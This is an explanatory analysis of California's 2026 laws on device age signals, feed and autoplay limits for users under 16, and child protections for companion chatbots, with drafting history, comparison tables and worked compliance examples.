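|---|---|
| Someone visits a website and never installs its app | The duty to request a signal begins when a user downloads and launches an app |
| Someone installs a program from its maker's own site, and no covered store carries it | The act covers developers whose apps are in a store that distributes other companies' apps |
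| Someone uses a plug-in, or a game that runs only inside another app | The act excludes stores for such add-ons |
| The operating system has no account setup feature | Its provider has no duty to ask for an age |
| The distributor of an open-source operating system is exempt | It doesn't count as an operating system provider |
| Someone set up the device before 2027 | The provider has until the end of June 2027 to offer the age screen, and the owner may ignore it |

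The browser is the largest of these gaps in everyday use. If a teenager watches videos on a company's website and never installs its app, the company has no occasion to request a signal. If she has the app and signs in to the website with the same account, what the company knows about her age carries over to the website. It probably doesn't carry over when she browses without signing in, because the rule for websites refers to users who create an account or log in.

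Browsers are apps, so the developer of a browser in a covered store will receive the user's bracket. The developer has no duty to pass the bracket to the sites the user visits, and is prohibited from doing so unless the DAAA requires it. A browser company could therefore know that a user is 12 and be unable to tell a website whose operator wants that information.

The act covers a "computer, a mobile device, or any other general-purpose computing device", but it is debatable whether that includes devices such as games consoles and televisions that run streaming apps.

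A missing signal doesn't prove that a user is an adult. The act creates actual knowledge only for a developer that "receives a signal", and its rule on clear and convincing information compares that information with a signal already received. Without a signal, neither rule applies, and the developer has to use the other law's own test. For AB 1709, that means the age rules in SB 976.

### Open-source systems and the Android question

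Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, has many versions, called distributions, some of which are maintained by volunteers. EFF objected that the 2025 act suited Apple, Google and Microsoft but made little sense for such projects, which often have no lawyers and little or no revenue. It added that most of these systems have no central user accounts and that some projects avoid collecting personal data on principle. One project had already responded by blocking all users in California.

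An amendment in March limited the age-screen duty to systems with an account setup feature. This may not have helped the many Linux distributions that ask the person installing them to create a local account, with a name and password that stay on the computer, because the act doesn't distinguish local accounts from online ones. The May amendment went further, excluding anyone who distributes an operating system or an app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software".

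CyberInsider (2026) concluded that the exclusion appears to cover conventional Linux distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, along with GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system built from Android's open-source code. It also noted that a separate change could mean the duties on apps don't apply to software libraries, which other programs use and Linux users install through package managers.

Google publishes the core of Android under an open-source licence that permits copying and modification, but most Android phones sold in the United States also carry Google software that is not licensed this way, including the Play store. It is unclear whether Google could claim the exemption.

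Read literally, the exclusion might cover Google, because it applies to a "person or entity", not to a particular product, and Google distributes an operating system under an open licence. But the exclusion also mentions applications, and Microsoft distributes open-source applications such as Windows Terminal. If publishing one open-source program were enough, Microsoft would escape its duties for Windows, and the act would regulate almost nobody. Courts usually avoid interpretations that defeat a law's purpose.

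On the more sensible reading, the exemption depends on the software on the device in question. A buyer of an ordinary Android phone isn't allowed to copy and redistribute everything that came on it, so Google would remain an operating system provider for that phone. CyberInsider took the same view, listing Android with the proprietary platforms. But the wording leaves room for dispute. EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) noted in May that it was unclear how the exemption would apply to an open-source system built into a commercial product, and the legislature passed the clause without resolving the point. CyberInsider raised the same doubt about SteamOS, which the games company Valve builds from Linux and distributes with proprietary software.

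If Google did win exemption, the Play store would still have to request a signal from the phone's operating system provider, but no company would have a duty to supply one. The same will be true on Linux, where stores that offer games and the developers of those games must request a signal, but an exempt distribution does not have to supply one. A teenager could install Linux to avoid the signal, although entering a false birth date is much easier.

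### How AB 1856 reached its final form

Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote the 2025 act, originally wanted it to cover websites too. That version passed its first Assembly committee 13 to 0, but technical and policy complications later led her to narrow it. By September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate had limited the act to operating system providers and app developers.

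When Newsom signed that version in October 2025, he urged the legislature to address a problem before 2027. Streaming services and video game developers had told him that the law did not fit products with family accounts and profiles on several devices. According to the committee analyses, AB 1856 began with that request. CyberInsider instead traced the bill to the worries of Linux developers and EFF, which did shape it, but the open-source exclusion did not appear until May.

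The bill changed repeatedly over the following months, as the versions and votes on CalMatters show.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 February | Wicks introduces a bill with only minor wording changes |
| 19 March | The bill drops the definition of every "user" as a child, and exempts systems without account setup |
| 6 April | It extends to online services, including websites, and lets information about a subaccount override the signal |
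| 23 April | Separate duties for browsers and certain websites replace the general reference to online services |
| 18 May | The open-source exclusion appears |
| 26 May | The Assembly passes the bill, 68 to 1 |
| 1 July | The duties for browsers and websites disappear |
| 21 August | Developers gain good-faith protection |
| 26 and 27 August | Both houses approve the final text with no votes against |

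Wicks declined to write a special rule for streaming. The MPA had proposed letting "family account applications" check ages from their own data, but according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, this would work for only some developers. The rule on clear and convincing information applies to every app, so a game or music service with family accounts can also use it.

The browser proposal caused the larger fight. An operating system would have sent the user's age bracket to the browser, which would have passed it to websites on request. Sites would have had to request it whenever a user visited, but only if another law required them to verify ages. EFF overstated the plan's scope in a May post that described it as covering "all web browsers and websites", although each new age-check law would have added more sites.

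Supporters thought the original act was easy to bypass. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, argued that children constantly move between apps, browsers and websites and should be protected on all of them. The Los Angeles Unified School District, another supporter, wrote that the Newsom administration had requested the bill's changes, including the browser framework.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that the 2025 model worked partly because app stores are centralised, while access to the web is more fragmented and not always tied to one operating system. TechNet, another industry group, objected to the earlier wording about online services and thought it premature to add duties before anyone had tested the existing ones. EFF warned that more companies would handle age data and that the system would cover more lawful speech. The drafters had not worked out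 the engineering. Browsers could send the signal "in any technically feasible manner", and the Assembly committee expected to refine the plan later.

The Senate's privacy committee approved the bill on 29 June with amendments that removed the proposal. The spring drafts had limited a developer's actual knowledge to times when the user opened the app or website on the device that sent the signal. The July text extended it again to the developer's own website and other versions of the app. The bill no longer covered independent websites, but a company with an app could not disclaim that knowledge by sending users to its website.

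On 15 July Alajaji (2026), writing for EFF, told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the group was withdrawing its opposition to AB 1856 because the open-source exemption and the removal of browsers and websites had resolved its main objections. EFF was now neutral on the amendments but did not support the system. In a blog post the same day, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, Alajaji (2026) maintained that the 2025 act was unconstitutional and that nobody should have to give an age to use the internet.

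A Senate analysis still listed the industry groups MPA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents on 22 August, the day after the last amendments, but the TechNet objection it quoted was to an earlier version of the bill.

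## Addictive feeds and users under 16

AB 1709 ties what a teenager sees on social media to the age her device reports. From 1 January 2027, platforms may not show Californians under 16 a recommended feed or play videos to them automatically. Platforms must also check every user's age, including adults', before offering either feature. The bill's author, Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, first proposed banning accounts for under-16s, as Australia does. The final version allows them accounts without the two features. It passed both houses with no votes against, according to Common Sense Media, which supported the bill. Google, Meta and TikTok have since challenged the law, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

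### Feeds and autoplay

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), names two "addictive features": an addictive feed and autoplay. The Attorney General can add others by regulation but had added none by 4 November 2026, according to Meta's complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026).

Some descriptions of the law list more features because they follow earlier drafts. The April version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), also named notifications and endless scroll. Lowenthal agreed to drop both in June. They now appear only in the law's opening findings, which explain why the legislature acted but don't restrict anything. GovBuddy's own summary is also out of date and still describes a ban on accounts. Under the final text, a 15-year-old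 can scroll endlessly through posts from people she follows.

An addictive feed shows a user several pieces of media that other users made or shared, and selects or ranks them using information about the user or her device. Even partial use of such information is enough. The definition comes almost word for word from SB 976, the 2024 law on feeds for minors, and has seven exceptions, which a platform can combine:

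- The information isn't persistently tied to the user or device and doesn't concern her past interactions with other people's media.
- It consists of search terms that aren't persistently tied to her or her device.
- It consists of privacy or accessibility settings she chose, technical details of the device, or a signal about whether she is a minor.
- She expressly asked for the particular post or creator, or asked to block or prioritise it, and any audio or video doesn't play automatically.
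- The media are private messages between users.
- The next item comes from an existing sequence by the same creator or source, and doesn't play automatically.
- The selection is necessary to comply with AB 1709.

A platform should therefore be able to lawfully show a teenager a list of the newest posts from accounts she follows, or search results that aren't based on her history. The third exception lets the platform use the age signal to hide unsuitable posts from her without the list counting as an addictive feed.

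EFF's *Request for veto* (2026) calls what remains a "dysfunctional, stripped-down version of social media". That will be truer of some apps than others. A teenager who mainly wants to see her friends' photographs loses little, but an app built around recommended videos from strangers would have to work quite differently for her.

A covered platform is any website or app that offers an addictive feature as "a significant part of the service", except cloud storage and services where users interact only through purchases and reviews. Because the text refers to an addictive feature, and not an addictive feed as Orrick's tracker describes it, autoplay alone could be enough. The law doesn't define autoplay, so a streaming service that plays the next episode automatically might be a covered platform, even though its content comes from studios and not from users.

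*AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a June analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, set out amendments with a narrower definition that would have covered only social media platforms unless the Attorney General added other services. The enacted definition covers websites and apps "including, but not limited to" social media. A streaming company could still argue that autoplay isn't a significant part of its service, or that its version isn't "intended to maximize engagement", the law's phrase for addictive features. The state would probably reply that the legislature had already listed autoplay among those features.

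### Accounts with the features removed

A platform can keep users under 16 by offering them accounts with no addictive features. Otherwise, it must delete their accounts and the associated personal information.

The text doesn't provide for a warning, a waiting period or an appeal before deletion. An adult who uses a tablet registered to her child could lose years of photographs on a platform that doesn't admit under-16s, unless the platform already held clear and convincing information about her real age. On a platform that offers the restricted accounts, the same mistake would make her lose her recommendations but not her account.

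The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) had urged lawmakers to replace the account ban with limits on design, and it praised the result. The law's findings still include a defense of "a minimum age requirement for social media use", which the law no longer imposes.

The age limit dates from the original ban. According to the Assembly committee, the limit follows Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that addictive content does the most damage during puberty. In support of the bill, Haidt and Ravi Iyer wrote that at least half of girls are still in puberty on their 15th birthday, and at least half of boys on their 16th.

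The committee's evidence on harm mostly concerns time spent on social media. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, for example, girls who used it for more than five hours a day had 50% more depressive symptoms than girls who used it for under three hours. Among boys, the difference was 35%. The committee acknowledged that some scholars, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, see only correlation in such data. Studies like this support concern about heavy use, but they don't show how much of the harm would disappear if a 15-year-old used the same app without the recommended feed.

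### The signal first, SB 976 second

When a platform is "unable to verify" a user's age through the device signal, it must use the age determination under SB 976 instead. This applies to both existing and new accounts.

The Senate committee described the fallback as a rule for devices that send no signal, and said this sequence would spare platforms from checking the same user twice. On this reading, a platform can't switch to SB 976 just because it doubts a signal.

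SB 976 depends only on whether a user is at least 18, while AB 1709 applies to users under 16. A finding that a user is an adult satisfies both laws, but a platform that knows only that she may be a minor can't tell whether AB 1709 applies to her.

| | AB 1709 | SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Under 16 | Under 18 |
| Connection to California | The user lives there | The minor is there |
| Features | Addictive feeds, autoplay, and any the Attorney General adds | Addictive feeds, and notifications at night and during school hours (a court has blocked the notification rule for now) |
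| Parental consent | Makes no difference | Allows the features |
| Age check | Device signal, then the SB 976 determination | Actual knowledge or a reasonable determination that the user is an adult |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General or a local public prosecutor | Attorney General |
| Penalties | Up to $25,000 per minor if negligent, $50,000 if knowing | Civil action by the Attorney General |

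How well a platform can apply the age limits of 16 and 18 depends partly on how it checks age. A driver's licence gives a birth date, so a platform that reads one can apply both limits. A face estimate gives an approximate age, which is much more useful for a user who looks 12 than for one who looks 16. A digital proof that shows only whether a user is over 18 can't separate a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old.

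Parental consent makes the mismatch more serious. The June draft of AB 1709 referred to all of SB 976's rule on feeds, including the part that lets parents consent. The final text refers only to the part on determining age. A platform that turns on the feed for a 14-year-old with a parent's consent would therefore comply with SB 976 but break AB 1709. To avoid this, it needs to find out whether a minor is under 16 before acting on a parent's consent.

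### The Attorney General's rules

Neither law has final regulations yet. AB 1709 allows the Attorney General to issue them but sets no deadline. SB 976 requires him to adopt rules on age assurance and parental consent by 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27006*. His department published a proposal in May 2026 and accepted comments until 30 June.

The California Department of Justice was still reviewing those comments on 24 November, according to its rulemaking page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The state's Office of Administrative Law must then examine the rules and can take 30 working days, so its review could have run past 1 January even if the department had submitted the rules that day. New York's Attorney General released final rules for a similar law in July, as Inside Privacy reported in *New York Publishes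 Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026).

If the rules are late, then from 1 January platforms will have to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable determination, and the proposal will be their best guide.

According to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains the proposal, a DAAA signal can give a platform actual knowledge that a user is an adult or a minor. Under the proposal, a platform could show the feed without any further check if it received an "18 or over" signal and had no clear and convincing information to the contrary.

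Without a signal, the platform would need a better method than a typed birthday. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) listed the acceptable kinds:

- biological or behavioural signals, such as a face estimate or patterns of use
- verified information other than age
- cryptographic techniques
- government identification
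- any method that meets ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance

A platform couldn't make government identification the only option. It also couldn't rely on a user's own declaration of age, on terms of service that exclude minors, or on a payment method that minors can use. If a check was inconclusive, the platform would have to treat the user as a possible minor and withhold the feed.

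The department decided against a minimum accuracy rate because it wanted to allow for new technology. Platforms would instead have to test their methods and publish figures on how well they identify minors. This gives companies freedom, but they can't know in advance how many errors are too many.

The proposal treats the same unverified birth date differently depending on where a user enters it. The department considers a date typed into an app to be a self-declaration that is too easy to falsify, but if the user types that date into her phone's setup screen, the resulting signal counts as actual knowledge. One defence is that an adult is supposed to enter the date on the phone, before any particular app gives a child a reason to lie, though this doesn't help when a 15-year-old sets up the phone himself.

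Another provision of the proposed rule could interfere with the order of checks in AB 1709. SB 976 allows a platform to use age-check data to comply with SB 976 or another applicable law, but the proposed rule would allow its use only to comply with the SB 976 regulations. Read strictly, the rule would prevent a platform that had read a user's birth date for SB 976 from using it to apply AB 1709's age limit of 16, even though AB 1709 directs the platform to rely on the SB 976 determination. The Attorney General could remove the conflict by restoring the statute's wording.

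AB 1709 has no privacy rules of its own. The June draft limited how platforms could use age-check data and banned its use in advertising, but the final text omits that section. The limits come instead from the DAAA, which covers the signal, and SB 976, which covers data from the substitute check.

### Three users, with and without a signal

The examples below apply AB 1709 together with the proposed SB 976 rules, which may still change.

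If a 14-year-old's phone sends a platform the age range "13 to 15", the platform can't give her a recommended feed or autoplay, even if her parents consent. It can offer her an account that shows posts from people she follows, or delete her account.

If the platform receives no age signal for a user under 16, it relies on the age check under SB 976. If the check finds that she is a minor or is inconclusive, the platform withholds the addictive feed, which is the right outcome under AB 1709. But because the check doesn't test whether she is under 16, the platform doesn't know whether it may accept a parent's consent, or whether it must delete her account if it doesn't offer restricted accounts. If a face estimate wrongly puts her over 18, she gets the same access as an adult.

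AB 1709 doesn't apply to a 17-year-old whose age signal is "16 to 17", but SB 976 still requires a parent's consent before she can have a recommended feed. Under the proposed rules, the platform must first ask whether she wants it to contact a parent. The department added this step after hearing concerns about LGBTQ+ children who don't want their parents to know which platforms they use. Autoplay on its own is lawful for her, but a list of posts from accounts she follows loses its exception under SB 976 if the videos play automatically.

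The mismatch between the two laws most hurts a 17-year-old for whom the platform has no age signal. The SB 976 check may show only that she isn't an adult. Her parent can consent, but the platform still can't be sure that she is at least 16. A cautious company would withhold the feed and autoplay until it had a birth date or a signal, so she could lose features that both laws allow her to have.

Suppose an adult's device sends no signal because she ignored the age screen on an older phone. The platform might conclude from years of account activity that she is an adult, or it might ask for a selfie or a document. If it can't decide whether she is an adult, she keeps her account but without the recommended feed or autoplay. She could appeal by sending more information, and the platform would have to explain its decision in writing.

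Her quickest solution would be to enter her birth date in the phone's settings. Every app that requested the signal would then receive "18 or over". It is unclear whether a platform could suggest this to her, because the DAAA's ban on prompting users to change their age information might not cover someone who has never entered an age.

The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that operators with the largest user bases will spend an average of $82,707 on age assurance in the first year, plus about $9,500 on parental consent and reporting. The department predicted little effect on jobs, partly because it expected most businesses to learn ages from the signal sent by users' devices. That may happen eventually, but probably not in early 2027, when most older phones won't yet have an age to send.

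A platform must also work out whether each law covers a user, and the device signal doesn't include where the user lives. AB 1709 protects California residents, while SB 976 protects minors who are in the state. A 15-year-old from Nevada visiting Los Angeles is therefore covered by SB 976 but not AB 1709, and a Californian of the same age visiting Nevada is covered only by AB 1709.

### Penalties for 1,000 minors

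The maximum penalties under AB 1709 are much higher than those under the DAAA. The table's figures are for a hypothetical company that commits one violation for each of 1,000 affected minors.

| Law | Negligent | Knowing (AB 1709) or intentional (DAAA) |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 | $25 million | $50 million |
| DAAA | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

The two laws penalize different conduct. A platform violates the DAAA if it fails to request the signal, and AB 1709 if it gives an addictive feature to someone under 16. A platform that negligently did both might face both penalties, which would total up to $27.5 million for 1,000 minors. For 100,000 minors, the AB 1709 penalty for negligence alone could reach $2.5 billion, although a court must consider the platform's size, how serious and long-lasting the violation was, and the platform's good faith efforts to comply.

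The signal also makes the higher AB 1709 penalty easier to impose. The law treats a platform that receives "13 to 15" as knowing the user's age bracket, so a platform that still shows the feed would struggle to argue that the violation was merely negligent.

### Whether a wrong signal is an excuse

AB 1709 forbids a platform from giving a 14-year-old a recommended feed, even if the child's phone reports "18 or over". The ban has no exception for honest mistakes. The law also requires "reasonable measures" to ensure that users under 16 don't receive addictive features. The DAAA's good-faith protection may not cover claims under AB 1709, in which case the platform would need a defence within AB 1709 itself.

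The company's best argument is that it did what the law required. The DAAA treats the company as knowing the girl is an adult, which makes a knowing violation hard to prove. It would also be strange to call the company negligent for relying on the source the legislature told it to use.

The state could answer that the duty to take reasonable measures is separate from the duty to check age, and would add very little if requesting the signal always satisfied it. AB 1709 also mentions good faith only as a factor in setting the penalty, which suggests that a platform can act in good faith and still violate the law.

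The platform has the better argument if the false signal was all it had, but a weaker one if it ignored other evidence. A parent's report that the girl is 14 might not amount to clear and convincing information, but a reasonable company would investigate it. The proposed SB 976 rules would require operators to have a process for such reports, and to consider data they already use for marketing or for choosing content. Courts might treat those rules as a guide to what is reasonable under AB 1709. Companies also have good reason to want the Attorney General to answer the question directly in regulations under AB 1709, which he could do.

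### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 creates a commission that can advise the state on the accuracy, effectiveness, privacy and feasibility of age assurance technology for any online service that must check ages under state or federal law. The commission may also examine how age limits affect different groups of young people, and may comment on regulations under AB 1709.

The governor appoints four of the commission's seven members. The Attorney General and the leaders of the two houses of the legislature appoint one each. Members serve without pay and should have expertise in fields such as child psychology, technology and education. At least one must have experience in LGBTQ+ civil rights or LGBTQ+ youth policy. The commission reports to the governor and legislature by 1 January each year.

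According to the Assembly committee, Australia's online safety regulator inspired the idea, but the Californian body has much less power. It can't make rules or penalise companies, and the state doesn't have to follow its advice. The June draft required the Attorney General to consult the body before issuing regulations, and required the body's annual report to include platforms' compliance rates. The final law contains neither requirement.

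The law also gives the commission no power to demand data from companies. If the proposed SB 976 rules take effect, the commission could use the accuracy figures that platforms would have to publish, but those figures would describe the platforms' own age checks. A platform that relies on the device signal doesn't have to determine users' ages itself, so the published reports may contain little about how often the signal is wrong.

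## AI chatbots and other services used by children

A company that runs a companion chatbot can comply with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, either by finding out which of its users are under 18 and protecting those users, or by protecting everyone as if they were children. AB 2246, which replaces California's 2022 design code, offers a similar choice to online businesses whose services children are likely to use. A popular chatbot will often fall under both laws.

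About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). SB 1119 later passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

### Which chatbots count as companions

SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from the 2025 chatbot law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 243* (2025). The term covers an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like replies, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise concluded that a chatbot's purpose does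 not determine whether the law covers it, unless one of the law's exemptions applies.

Two Assembly committees described general assistants differently. In June, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers designed to form lasting bonds with users. Two weeks later, the privacy committee wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". The privacy committee's view fits the text better. The law exempts a bot that people use only for productivity or technical assistance, but many people also confide in ChatGPT. In an August 2025 letter to colleagues, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) said SB 243 needed to cover general-purpose models for this reason. TechNet, which opposed SB 1119 in its June form, also thought the definition covered general assistants.

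A bot used only for customer service is exempt from the definition of a companion chatbot, so an airline's bot that only rebooks flights is not covered. But if the airline built the bot on a general model without restricting its topics, and a teenager talks to it every night about being lonely, it is debatable whether the bot is still used only for customer service. Restricting the bot to customer service topics would make the exemption more certain.

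A game character is exempt only if it is part of a video game, is limited to replies about that game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. For example, a shopkeeper that can only discuss the goods it sells in the game is exempt, but one that runs on a language model and will discuss the player's parents' divorce is not. The latter is a companion chatbot if it can also sustain a relationship across sessions.

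SB 1119 also exempts chatbots that employers provide only to their staff and chatbots that colleges provide only for educational settings. It has no similar exemption for high schools, where most students are under 18.

### Learning ages or protecting everyone

An operator that chooses to learn users' ages must do so through the DAAA, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If it can't, it must rely on the SB 976 determination of whether the user is an adult. This fallback works better for chatbots than for feeds, because SB 976 and SB 1119 both apply to users under 18. It is awkwardly worded, though, because it refers to a determination "made pursuant to" SB 976, a law for platforms with addictive feeds. A chatbot company without a feed makes no such determination, so it presumably has to apply SB 976's standard itself.

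The operator can instead give every user the child protections. The time limits and other default settings must then stay in place unless the operator has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". For a chatbot app, an "18 or over" signal provides that knowledge.

The DAAA requires a developer with an app in a covered store to request the signal whichever option it chooses. A company that applies the child protections to everyone will still learn many users' age brackets, and it can lift the time limits for known adults. But it can't give those adults a chatbot that flirts or claims to have feelings, because the rules on what the chatbot may say are not default settings that it can change.

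This would have little effect on the maker of a homework helper, but a company that sells simulated romance to adults would lose its product. Padilla's office describes the law as requiring "mandatory age assurance", but in practice only the romance company would need it.

The second option may also have a loophole. Most of the law applies only to operators that allow child users "once age has been determined". A company that extends the required protections to all users, and so never determines anyone's age, could argue that it doesn't have to do risk assessments or audits, since neither is among those protections. The state would reply that the legislature can't have meant to excuse a company because it didn't check ages, and a court would probably agree.

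### What changes for a user under 18

An operator that admits minors must give them these default settings:

| Setting | Under 16 | 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of past conversations in new ones | Off | Off, unless the operator has effective safety controls |
| Push notifications | Off | Off |
| Longest single session | One hour | One hour |
| Total time per day | Two hours | Two hours |
| Parent can block access completely | Yes | Not required |

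Only a parent can change the defaults, and only from an account linked to the child's. The law doesn't specify how an operator should check that a linked account belongs to a parent. A 17-year-old studying for an exam with a general assistant would have to stop after two hours if her account wasn't linked to a parent's. TechNet objected that time limits suitable for a companionship app might not suit an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots, but it doesn't stop her from switching to another company's.

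The memory rule has exceptions. A chatbot may use information it needs to keep a child safe or to apply the child's preferences. Older teenagers may also return to saved conversations, as long as the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The June draft was much stricter and would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented to memory.

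The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or the use of drugs or alcohol
- engaging in obscene or sexually abusive material
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from sharing safety concerns with a suitable adult
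- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context

The full list has 14 items. The June draft prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition was too subjective. The final wording on praise is simpler, but operators will still have to judge when praise is excessive.

Every operator that admits minors needs a crisis protocol that refers a child to a hotline or similar service. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent, give the child direct access to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. The June version of the bill would have required the operator to notify a linked parent within 12 hours when a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm.

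If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

The law bans advertising to children based on their activity across other companies' services. It also bars operators from selling data gathered through the chatbot, or from using a child's personal information to target advertising in a chat. An operator may still show a labelled advertisement based on the child's age, approximate location, device, or interest in a product during the session. But the DAAA bars the operator from passing the child's age bracket to an advertising network.

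### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows minors to use it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Earlier versions of the bill required an assessment every year. The final text does not require yearly assessments for a chatbot that never changes, but most companies update their models too often for this to matter. The operator must also publish a child safety policy that explains, among other things, how it identifies users who are likely to be children.

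An independent auditor must check the operator's compliance every two years, and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained that audits and assessments would burden small companies most. The exemption partly addresses this complaint, but small companies still have to do the risk assessments.

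The operator sends a summary of the audit to the Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Both have the same deadlines and the same exemption for smaller companies.

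### Companies that bar minors

An operator that doesn't admit minors is exempt from SB 1119's requirements for a child safety policy, parental controls, risk assessments and audits. It still has to determine users' ages, and from July 2027 it must publish a general description of how it does so and keep that description accurate.

A company could not rely only on terms of service that forbid minors, because it would not have determined anyone's age. It would have to use the device's age signal or the SB 976 standard, or else protect every user.

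Barring minors is therefore the cheapest option for a company with few young customers. When Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025, he warned that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. SB 1119 gives some companies a reason to impose such a ban, though it doesn't require one.

### Dates and the six-month gap

Most sections have their own start date. The rest take effect on 1 January, the usual date for new California laws and the one Orrick gives for the law as a whole.

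| Section | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 22602 (amended) | Ends SB 243's special duties to known minors | 1 January 2027 |
| 21811 | Learning ages or protecting everyone | 1 January 2027 |
| 21816 | Penalties and lawsuits | 1 January 2027 |
| 21812 | Risk assessments, published policies and child protections | 1 July 2027 |
| 21812.5 | Notice to parents and preservation of records | 1 July 2027 |
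| 21813 | Advertising, personal data and manipulative design | 1 July 2027 |
| 21812(d)(6) | First test of the interface with children and parents | By 1 January 2028 |
| 21815 | Attorney General's system for public complaints | By 1 January 2028 |
| 21814 | First audit, for a chatbot already available by then | By 1 January 2029 |

SB 243 requires an operator to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. TechNet complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of rules. The final version of SB 1119 removes these older duties in January, but their replacements don't begin until July.

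For six months, an operator will have to determine users' ages even though neither chatbot law will require it to act on the result. The option of protecting all users will also have no practical effect during that time, because the protections will not yet be in force.

During this period, SB 243 still requires operators to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. AB 2246's general duty to prevent harm to children begins in January and would cover most popular chatbots. Companies can also keep their existing break reminders, and would have little reason to remove them for half a year.

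### Who can sue

| Law | Who can sue | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| SB 1119 | The Attorney General and other public prosecutors | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| SB 1119 | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages |
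| AB 2246 | The Attorney General and other public prosecutors | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

A family can sue under SB 1119 if an operator violates the rules on crisis protocols, default settings or what a chatbot may say, but not simply because the operator failed to determine a child's age. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Earlier drafts allowed punitive damages, which the final law omits.

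SB 243's special duties applied only to a user the operator "knows is a minor". SB 1119 instead defines a child by actual age. If a 13-year-old's phone sends "18 or over" and the chatbot simulates a romance with her, she is still a child user. As with AB 1709, it is unclear whether relying on the signal would excuse the operator.

### How chatbot companies determine age

OpenAI uses both the age a user declares and its own estimate of the user's age. It began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In August it launched a version of ChatGPT with extra protections (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

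The age estimate can change, so an account may move to the teen version even after its owner has used the adult one, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The owner then receives an email and a prompt to verify her age through Persona, an outside service. If she proves that she is an adult, the teen protections end. OpenAI is also gradually starting to move teenagers who turn 18 to the adult version automatically, according to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

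OpenAI predicts whether a user is under 18, but SB 1119's rules on memory and parental blocking change at 16. The device signal shows whether a user is under 16 as well as whether they are under 18, so it would be useful to OpenAI even if the company trusted its own prediction more than the signal.

The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis also listed measures other companies had taken. Character.AI had announced a ban on users under 18 and introduced age verification. Meta had added parental controls and time limits for its chatbots, Google had tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini, and xAI had launched a children's mode with a PIN that keeps children from turning it off. Apart from Character.AI's age verification, these measures mostly apply after a company or parent has identified a user as a child.

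### OpenAI's support for the bill

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after child safety and civil society groups criticised its contents and the process. SB 1119 built on that proposal.

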